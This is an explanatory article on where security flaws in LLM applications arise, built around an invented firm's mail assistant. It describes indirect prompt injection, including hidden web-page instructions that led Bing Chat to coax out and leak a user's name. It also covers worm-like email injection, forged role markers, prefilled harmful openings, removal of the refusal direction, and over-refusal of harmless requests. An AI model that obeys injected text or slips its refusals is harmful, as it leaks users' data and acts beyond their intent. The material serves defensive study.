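# Where Security Vulnerabilities in LLM Applications Come From, and Why Refusal Training Is Not Enough

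## What is an LLM application made of, and who can write to each part?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. An LLM application is a deployed product built around an LLM, such as a support chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that sorts and answers mail. It contains the model, the developer's standing instructions, document sources, stored notes about users, functions the model can call, and components from outside suppliers. The security of LLM applications is the study of how these parts fail, under attack or by accident, and how to limit the damage.

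The best-known safeguard, refusal training, is built into the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text (pretraining), its developer uses examples of good answers and human ratings to train it to decline requests judged harmful. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such further training as a way to curb harmful output. Refusal training deals mainly with the content of a request, but most security problems in an application depend on who wrote the request and what the software will do with the answer.

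### One request through a mail assistant

Marlow Joinery is an invented firm with nine staff and a mail assistant. The assistant can read the inbox, search a shared folder, remember preferences from day to day, and send mail. Ruth, who runs the office, asks it to find the timber supplier's latest message and answer the question in it about delivery dates.

The application combines Ruth's sentence with other text to form a context window, which is all the text the model receives for one response. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developer's standing instructions to work for Marlow, keep replies short and not discuss salaries. Memory, which is text saved from earlier sessions, comes next. Here it contains only a note that Ruth signs with her first name. The application then searches the shared files for passages that resemble the request and adds the best matches, including a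 delivery schedule. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Ruth's sentence comes last.

From all this the model generates text, in this case a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function outside the model. It gives the function's name (search the inbox) and its arguments (the supplier's name). Ordinary code, not the model, opens the mailbox under the permissions the firm gave the assistant, and adds the tool result, here the supplier's whole email, to the context window. The application then runs the model again. The model outputs a second tool call, to send a reply, and the code sends it. A final run produces the sentence Ruth sees on her screen, perhaps with a link she can click. An application that chooses and carries out several tool calls like this to finish a task is called an agent.

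By the last pass, the context window holds text from at least four people: the developer, Ruth, the colleague who typed the delivery schedule, and the supplier. The supplier has no account with the application, but he could get text into the context window by emailing the firm. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to instructions and data reaching the model through one channel, for reasons the next section explains.

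### The writers and their reach

The table lists who can write to each part of the assistant, which behaviour bad content there could change, and what that content could reach, either directly or through the model's later actions.

| Component | Who can write to it | What it can influence | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose pages the model's developer collects; people who write or rate example answers | The model's knowledge and habits, refusals included | Every application built on the model |
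| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | The model's developer; anyone who trains the model further or tampers with a copy on its way to the buyer | Every response | Whatever the application lets the model see or do |
| System prompt | The application's developer | The assistant's role and limits in every session | Every user's context window, and any secret the developer left in the prompt |
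| Retrieval store (the shared files) | Staff, and any client or contractor with upload rights | Answers to requests that match the entry | The sessions of everyone who asks about that subject |
| Memory | The application, from what users type and, in some designs, from what it fetches | Later sessions | The same user's future requests; other users' too, if the developer failed to keep memories apart |
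| Tools | Developers write the code and the descriptions; anyone who emails the firm supplies text that the inbox tool returns | The choice of the next tool call and its arguments | Inbox, shared files, outgoing mail |
| Outside packages | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | The code that runs before and after the model | Often everything the application's own process can open, passwords included |
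| User input | Staff with an account | The current response and its tool calls | Whatever the user's session permits |

Anyone can write to the tools part of the application, and tools can send mail in the firm's name. No other row in the table combines such open access with such direct power, although uploaded files come close if the firm accepts them from strangers.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers in much the same way. In their taxonomy, an attacker of a generative system can have four capabilities: control of some training data, control of the model's parameters, "query access" (the ability to send the model requests) and "resource control" (the ability to change documents or pages that the application takes in while it runs). In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) add people who tamper with the software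 supply chain and insiders who can change logs or settings. They also point out that one attacker can move between roles. Someone might begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a public page, wait until an agent retrieves it, and use the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

Two older ideas from computer security, trust boundaries and least privilege, describe where this goes wrong. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party with less authority to a component with more. The supplier's email crosses one when it enters the context window, and the model's output crosses another when the application turns it into an action under the firm's permissions. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs. Ruth's request needed one inbox search, one lookup in the shared files and one reply to one address. But the assistant always has permission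 to write to anyone about anything, so a mistake made while answering the supplier can have effects far beyond that task.

### Weakness, attack and harm

Vulnerability, threat, attack and risk have fixed meanings in security, and Natanzi and Tang define them for LLM systems. A vulnerability is a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. For example, Marlow's assistant will send files to any address, even when the only instruction to do so came from an outsider's email. A threat is the harmful event that the vulnerability makes possible, such as the firm's price list reaching a competitor. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause that event. Risk combines likelihood, exposure and impact, so the same vulnerability would matter much less if the firm's shared folder held only brochures.

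The harms are usually violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people see information, and the leaked price list violates it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct, and a reply that gives a customer the wrong bank details would violate it. Availability means that the service works when people need it, and an email that makes the assistant loop until the month's budget is spent would violate it.

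Three headings are not quite enough for LLM applications. Natanzi and Tang add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", meaning that the model cannot go beyond the user's intent, its tool permissions or the organisation's policy. Vassilev and colleagues add only misuse enablement, which covers attacks that get round restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. This addition is sensible, because a person who coaxes forbidden instructions out of a chatbot causes the owner a problem even if they read no secrets, alter no data and interrupt no service.

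### Jailbreak and prompt injection

That last case is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is the user. If a Marlow employee persuades the assistant to draft a convincing fraud letter, the likely victims are its recipients, and the firm and the model's developer have to answer for it.

Prompt injection is text from someone without authority that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content that the application fetches. The attacker is then a third party, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that the primary user is often the one harmed. Two of their examples concern a model built into an email program, where the user has asked for nothing improper. In one, an injected instruction makes the model forward certain messages to an inbox the attacker controls. In the other, a malicious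 email makes it send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the injection spreads like a worm.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. A user can inject a prompt directly by typing text that displaces the developer's instructions, and an outsider's email can carry a jailbreak. Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking may be a kind of prompt injection, or one of its goals. When the label is in doubt, it helps to ask who wrote the text and who bears the harm. The answers also show why a defence against one problem may do little against the other. For example, an injected instruction to forward a message looks like an ordinary request to a mail assistant, so a model trained to decline harmful requests may have no reason to decline it.

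### The lifecycle survey

Natanzi and Tang base their survey on the claim that LLM vulnerabilities "are best understood as failures of information flow, provenance, privilege, and state". The supplier's email can illustrate all four. Information flow is the route that text takes, here from a stranger's message into a context window that also holds private files, and then out by email. Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from, which the application may lose or fail to enforce once it has pasted everything together. Privilege here is the permission to send email. State is whatever remains after the session ends. If the assistant saves a line of the email to memory, that line will reappear in later sessions without the rest of the email.

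The survey then places attacks at eight stages:

1. data collection
2. pretraining
3. post-training alignment, which includes refusal training
4. packaging and supply chain
5. retrieval and memory
6. prompting and inference (running the model on a request)
7. tool and agent execution
8. deployment and maintenance

For Marlow, the first three stages are normally over before the firm buys anything. The survey treats the stages as security boundaries as well as a sequence in time, which helps clarify loose terms such as "poisoning". That word can refer to material planted in pretraining data, the shared files, a tool's description or memory, and each of these has a different writer and needs a different fix. One incident can also involve several stages. In the survey's example, a poisoned document contains an instruction disguised with unusual characters, which exposes the hidden prompt and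 then triggers a tool with too many permissions.

Natanzi and Tang compare deployments by describing each one as a tuple (M, C, D, T, A, H): the model, the pipeline that constructs its context, the data sources it can reach, its tools, the authority delegated to it, and human oversight. Two products can use the same model and differ in everything else. They treat risk as a function of exposure, the attack's feasibility, its impact, the maturity of the defences, and how well the organisation can reconstruct events afterwards. They never specify the function, so it serves as a checklist and cannot produce a score. They rate a public chatbot without tools as medium priority, and an email, calendar or browser agent as high priority because untrusted messages can trigger actions under the user's authority.

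These ratings are judgements, and the survey organises other people's findings without running experiments of its own. Its reference list needs checking because it gives the wrong title and authors for one paper on poisoned retrieval stores, but the framework does not depend on that entry. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) comes to a similar view from web security. In its opening example, an eavesdropper intercepts search queries in numerical form and reconstructs personal data from them. The paper attributes this failure to how the web page, the search components and the application's logic interact, so inspecting the model alone would miss it.

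### What OWASP and NIST classify

Practitioners more often meet the subject through a ranked list. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software risks, published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the order is as follows (the explanations are added):

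1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption: runaway use of computing time or money
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure: users reading back text that the developer meant to keep from them
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the numerical indexes behind document search
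10. Improper output handling: other software trusting the model's text without checking it

The categories are the same as in 2025, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight of them have changed position. The category once called system prompt leakage now has a broader name, "hidden context exposure." A separate OWASP list, from December 2025, covers autonomous agents.

OWASP (2026) changed its method more than its categories, testing its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the number at 7,714 and adds that the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded cases, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. Attackers may still find easier routes, or the people who log a leaked file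 may never learn that an email triggered the leak. Either way, first place reflects how dangerous practitioners think prompt injection is, not how often it happens. Expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, in a statement that OWASP published in early September, about a month after the list.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but they don't rank them. They leave out flaws that do damage without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, whereas OWASP includes misinformation whether or not anyone intended it.

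Suppose an outsider's email gets Marlow's assistant to send him the price list. In NIST's terms, this is an indirect prompt injection that uses resource control to compromise privacy. It involves the first three entries on OWASP's list. Under Natanzi and Tang's scheme, it would belong to the prompting and tool execution stages, and the question would be why an outside email could direct how the assistant used the firm's permission to send.

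## Why does a model act on text it was only asked to read?

The assistant can follow instructions in the supplier's email because the model receives the email in the same sequence as Ruth's request. The application starts with separate messages and joins them into that sequence before the model runs.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents a message format called harmony, in which every message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order. Marlow's standing instructions would go under "developer", Ruth's sentence under "user" and the supplier's email under "tool". In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) said that ordinary code assigns these roles. It also called the user role "a catch-all for data" that a developer wants to supply, so the same label could cover both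 a person's request and a document that person had never read.

A template then writes all the messages out as one string, with special markers showing each message's role and where it begins and ends. A program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. The markers become numbers too. The model converts each number into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which every token can affect the processing of the tokens after it. The model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

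Nothing in this arithmetic checks who wrote a token. The supplier's words go through the same weights as the developer's, and a role marker is one more token that influences the result. The marker has an effect only because the training data contained many conversations in which the answers followed the text under a system marker and gave less weight to text under a tool marker. It is therefore a learned cue that other cues can outweigh.

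One such cue is style. Text under a user marker usually looks like a question or request, so a model can learn to associate that wording with the user role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of wording from that of role markers. It wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to recognise the role. Only the markers differed, so the probes could not learn to rely on wording. Applied to injected text, the probes showed that the model internally represented the text as the role it imitated, whatever its real marker.

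Attackers can also imitate the markers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an attack called ChatInject, which uses forged role templates to make a tool's output look more privileged. The application itself can give untrusted text too high a rank, without any forgery. If Marlow's developer pasted passages from the shared folder into the system message, a client's uploaded file would have the highest rank, and a model trained to respect rank would give it more influence.

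### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a reliable fix. SQL is the language in which applications send commands to a database. Suppose Marlow's website lets customers check an order by typing their surname, and careless code pastes the surname into a command:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = '[typed text]'`

The database's parser, which interprets commands, receives only the finished string and treats the second quotation mark as the end of the name. A visitor can therefore type a quotation mark followed by some SQL, and the parser will treat that SQL as part of the command. This attack is called SQL injection.

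A parameterised query sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this first, which determines the operations it will perform. The surname arrives separately and fills the gap. The database doesn't have to recognise an attack to prevent it, because parsing is already over. It can only compare the typed text with the surnames in its table, even if the text is a valid SQL command.

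A language model has no such gap. It has no parser that settles the instructions before the data arrives, and nowhere to put text where its meaning can't affect what the model does next. For many tasks, such a place would be useless anyway. A database can look up a surname without understanding it, but the assistant can't answer the supplier's question, as Ruth asked, unless the meaning of his email affects the reply.

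Singh and colleagues map prompt injection to a group of established software weaknesses that includes SQL injection. This describes the symptom reasonably well, since data ends up acting as a command in both cases. But they note that surveys of conventional web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, depend on both.

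### From hijacked prompts to hidden web pages

The early attacks needed little skill. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 35 example application prompts for tasks such as correcting grammar. They studied goal hijacking, where a user makes the model print a chosen text instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking, where the user makes it print the developer's instructions. Their best hijacking attack made the model print a hostile sentence 58.6% of the time, and prompt leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time.

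Hijacking succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker's chosen text was harmless, more often than when it was hostile. Whatever made the model less likely to print hostile sentences was less effective at keeping it on its task. The most capable model tested was also the easiest to hijack, while attacks on the smallest succeeded only 13.8% of the time. Perez and Ribeiro assumed that the attacker was the user, who could hijack only their own session.

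*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection. The researchers hid instructions in a web page where a visitor would not see them, then opened the page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant, which could read it. The chat followed the instructions. In one session, the hidden instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, and the chat began asking about work and pen names. Once it had a name, it offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker, encoded in the address. The hidden instructions specified the goal but none of these tactics.

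Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft's protection covered what users typed but not the web pages Bing Chat read. Greshake and colleagues concluded that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled".

The evidence consists of demonstrations, so it shows what was possible in early 2023 but not how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers ran many of the tests on applications they had built themselves, with prepared content. An injection against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

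### Measuring the separation

A model can confuse data with instructions even when nobody is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client in which a model was told to summarise some emails without following any requests in them. One email contained a request for its recipient to send a confirmation, and the model called the send function.

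To measure this, they define a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data, whose output is a probability distribution over possible responses. Take a task s, a piece of data d, and a short extra instruction x, called the probe. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much two distributions differ, + joins two pieces of text, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. The formula compares the model's behaviour when the probe is in the data with its behaviour when the probe is in the instructions. If a model joins its two inputs into one text, the position of the probe makes no difference and the score is zero. A model that executes the probe only when it is in the instructions gets a high score.

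Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. Zverev and colleagues therefore choose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one test item, the model must judge whether a passage about a dull product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears, the model answered the question when it should have judged the tone.

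The measured separation score covers only the items where the model gives the answer word when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those items in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all items in which the model correctly gives the word when the probe is in the instructions. The test set, SEP, has 9,160 items.

The tests covered nine models, first with no special protection and then with the best of several prompts telling the model what to treat as data. The seven open models were also tested after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. The table gives separation first and utility second, in per cent.

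| Model | No protection | Best prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 / 83.3 | 62.6 / 59.7 | 93.3 / 16.5 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

Fine-tuning produced high separation between instructions and data. Llama-2 became good at ignoring probes in the data, but it also stopped answering most probes in the instructions, which it should have answered. Without protection, larger or newer models in a family tended to separate the two less well. Zverev and colleagues suggest that a capable model does both the task and the probe because it can manage them together.

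The exception is GPT-4 with a good prompt, which scored well on both measures. The researchers treat this result cautiously because GPT-4 had helped write the test items, and it still executed hundreds of probes it had been explicitly told to treat as data. The unprotected scores in the first column probably exaggerate the fault. The experiment put instructions in the system message and data in the user message, but developers train models to answer users, so a model that answers a question about crows in a user message is arguably doing its job.

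All nine models are from 2023 or 2024 and have long been replaced, but the test is still useful. *ASIDE* (2025) uses SEP to evaluate models whose architecture separates instructions from data, the direction Zverev and colleagues had recommended. It also measures utility in two ways, which matters because a model could score well on separation while becoming much less useful.

### Training a model to respect rank

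Developers can also strengthen the role cues through training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones ("aligned"). It should ignore one that does not fit ("misaligned"), or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

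"The Instruction Hierarchy" also trains a model to follow lower-ranked instructions when they are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For these examples, the paper uses a model to split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. It places the parts at different ranks, perhaps the poem in the system message and the language in the user's message. The model being trained then learns to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. Without such examples, it could learn to ignore everyone except the developer.

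When a lower-ranked instruction is misaligned, the training target is the answer the model would have given without seeing that instruction. To build examples for web browsing, Wallace and colleagues trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first. A Marlow version would contain Ruth's request and the supplier's email, with an added instruction to forward the price list. The target would be a normal reply about delivery dates. The target is the same whether or not the planted instruction is harmful, which is the main difference from refusal training.

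The trained model resisted attacks better on every main test, by up to 63% on attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. On two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks, it refused or ignored more requests than before. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

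"The Instruction Hierarchy" also used a rule for tool output that was too simple for an assistant like Marlow's. It treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as misaligned, although its own description of ideal behaviour allows a model to follow a link that says "click here" for the sports score the user wanted. Suppose the supplier writes, "Please confirm which sizes you need." The assistant should act on this request because Ruth has asked it to answer his question. If his next line asks for the price list, the assistant should ignore that. Both requests have the same rank, so the assistant can only tell which one to act on from what Ruth asked it to do.

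Later work uses more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to rank instructions on five levels. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of responses, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. "Gravity" refers to the view that violating the top level, the platform's safety policies, is more serious than violating a lower one. The paper compares the ban on tool output overriding those policies to a "no write up" rule in computer security. An operating system enforces such a rule with code that checks each attempt to write and blocks the forbidden ones, whereas preference training makes the forbidden response less probable.

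Ordinary training data has a similar effect, according to *When Context Gets Root*. Much of it now consists of chat and agent logs in which models nearly always obey the system prompt. New models learn from these logs to give the system prompt priority, and then produce more logs of the same kind.

### Can the flaw be removed?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this kind of training can't fully solve the problem. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. SQL injection can be fixed because a database processes commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Training on rank, marking the data and scanning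 for attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks an LLM will always be open to confusion, so its owners should make attacks less likely and limit the damage. He is especially wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, which can't cover the endless ways an attacker can reword an instruction.

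The argument makes a convincing case that nothing in the design of today's models guarantees they won't obey instructions in an email, and that good test results can't provide that guarantee. But it establishes much less about how often models must fail. With enough training, a system that only predicts tokens could still give a planted instruction a very small chance of success. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that experiments like theirs can't prove that existing techniques will never separate instructions from data.

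A statistical separation might still become good enough. People also receive requests and information through the same channel, and firms employ bookkeepers even though no one can guarantee that they will never pay a forged invoice. Firms train them, require a second signature on large payments, and accept some losses. Wallace and colleagues expect agents to need outside safeguards too, and mention browser warnings and spam filters as examples from today's internet. Both are useful even though they miss some threats.

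The comparison with people has limits. SEP measures how a model handles harmless questions that nobody has refined, while a fraudster can keep changing an email until it works. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 100 emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Thousands of firms may also use the same model, so a message that works on one assistant may work on many, whereas a trick that fools one bookkeeper may not fool the next. A later section covers how often attacks succeed against models trained to resist them.

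The second signature is also a control outside the bookkeeper, so the reply is close to David C's own advice. The two positions differ mainly on how much authority a well-trained model could safely have. If Marlow's assistant only drafts replies and Ruth reads them before they go out, a rare mistake takes a minute of her time. An assistant that can send the price list by itself needs a far lower error rate, and David C says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

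## What does refusal training do, and where does it stop?

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to decline, whoever makes them. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to decline anything, because it trains the model to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question about breaking into a house is an answer.

### How developers teach refusals

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write harmful requests and pair each one with a suitable refusal. For a request x and a refusal y, training adjusts the model π to reduce

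−Σ log π( y_t | x, y_<t )

Here y_t is the refusal's token at position t, y_<t is everything before it, and the sum runs over all positions. The total shrinks as the model assigns the refusal more probability.

In preference training, people choose the better of two responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from these choices to score any response. The chat model then generates responses, and the developer trains it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization, described in the previous section, trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate scoring model.

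Both methods need a lot of human labour. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, starts from a list of written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its draft answers using these principles. A model also uses them to judge pairs of answers, and its judgements replace human ratings of harm.

Refusal training usually stops a model from complying when someone simply asks for something forbidden. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful instructions to two small open models with and without safety training, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Safety training cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to zero for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to 2.1% for Gemma-7B. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a 2025 test by Chiang and colleagues in which a model running as a plain chatbot refused every malicious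 task.

### Why a reworded request can succeed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why a model may refuse a plain request but answer the same request in another form.

They call the first "competing objectives". Training rewards a chat model for predicting text well, for following instructions and for being safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these goals conflict. The training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, included a penalty for moving away from the original model and a term for predicting ordinary text. Safety was therefore one goal among several even during safety training. If an attacker adds harmless-looking instructions that a refusal would violate, the model's training to follow instructions can outweigh its training to refuse.

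The second is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a rare format without having learned to refuse it. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests in one unusual encoding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing, which the models should have handled well. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single method raised these rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and at least one method worked on every request. They then tried the three strongest methods on 317 new requests that neither model would answer when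 asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

The wording of the attacks mattered, as competing objectives would predict. When the researchers reversed one method's added instructions to favour refusal, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero. But Wei and colleagues could see only the commercial models' inputs and outputs, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

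Wei and colleagues think it is not enough for developers to add rare formats to the safety data and train against each new attack, even though both faults come from training. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted every attack of that kind, but for every request at least one other method worked. The researchers also argue that more data and larger models won't be enough, because a larger model learns more formats and safety training has to cover them all. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, and suggest that developers may need to include human values from pretraining onwards. The success rates they measured don't show how well these attacks would work on the models of 2026, whose developers have had three years to train against them.

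### How far into a response safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues studied where in a response safety training changes a model's behaviour. They gave harmful instructions to versions of Llama-2 and Gemma without safety training, and made every response begin with a short apology and refusal. Harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma, close to the rates with safety training. The models had learned from ordinary text that someone who opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. The safety-trained Llama-2 opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions.

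To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the two versions of each model along prepared harmful answers. At position k, both versions receive the request x and the harmful answer up to that point, y_<k. Each version then gives a probability to every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

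D_KL(k) = Σ_v π_aligned( v | x, y_<k ) · log [ π_aligned( v | x, y_<k ) / π_base( v | x, y_<k ) ]

Here π_aligned is the model with safety training and π_base is the model without it. The result is zero where the two agree. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

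An extreme case from the paper shows why ordinary tests can miss this. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes any test in which it writes its own opening. If the opening comes from somewhere else, the model completes the answer every time. In practice, some interfaces let users supply the first words of a response, random sampling can produce a harmful opening by chance, and some attacks search for text that makes one likely.

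Standard training does little to correct the fault. People who write demonstrations don't naturally write answers that start to help a burglar and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening, so it receives hardly any penalty for what it would write after one.

Qi and colleagues proposed training on the missing cases, which they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 256 sets of requests, harmful answers and refusals, together with ordinary tasks to preserve its other abilities. The refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of harmful test requests that produced a harmful answer.

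| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attack text optimised by computer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy worked best against the weakness it imitated, and about half of the optimised attacks still worked. The test also covered only one small model from 2023.

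Later work supports the view that developers can extend the effect of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with standard direct preference optimization in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of harm become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. These signals are weak at the response's own tokens but become strong if software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. An application could insert this marker partway through a response to check it for harm.

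### Refusal as a direction inside the model

A model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the average state for harmful requests and the average state for harmless ones, which gives a direction in that space.

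Removing this direction from a model's internal states made it answer harmful requests that it had previously refused. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can therefore disable refusals with little effect on its other abilities, and without any harmful training examples. Marlow's supplier can't do this by email, and Ruth can't do it if the firm rents its model over the internet. The danger is greater with open models, which anyone can download, change and pass on.

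The intervention did not remove all resistance. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues point out that someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the prompt out.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined 11 groups of refusals, including cases where a model lacks an ability or a request is unclear, and found a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a study by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the sign of harm, so a model that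 answers a forbidden question may still carry evidence in its internal numbers that the question was harmful.

### What further training can undo

A firm that fine-tunes a model can accidentally undo the model's refusal training. Marlow, for example, might fine-tune a model on old correspondence so that it writes in the firm's style. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such training on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and measured how often GPT-4 gave the answers the worst possible score.

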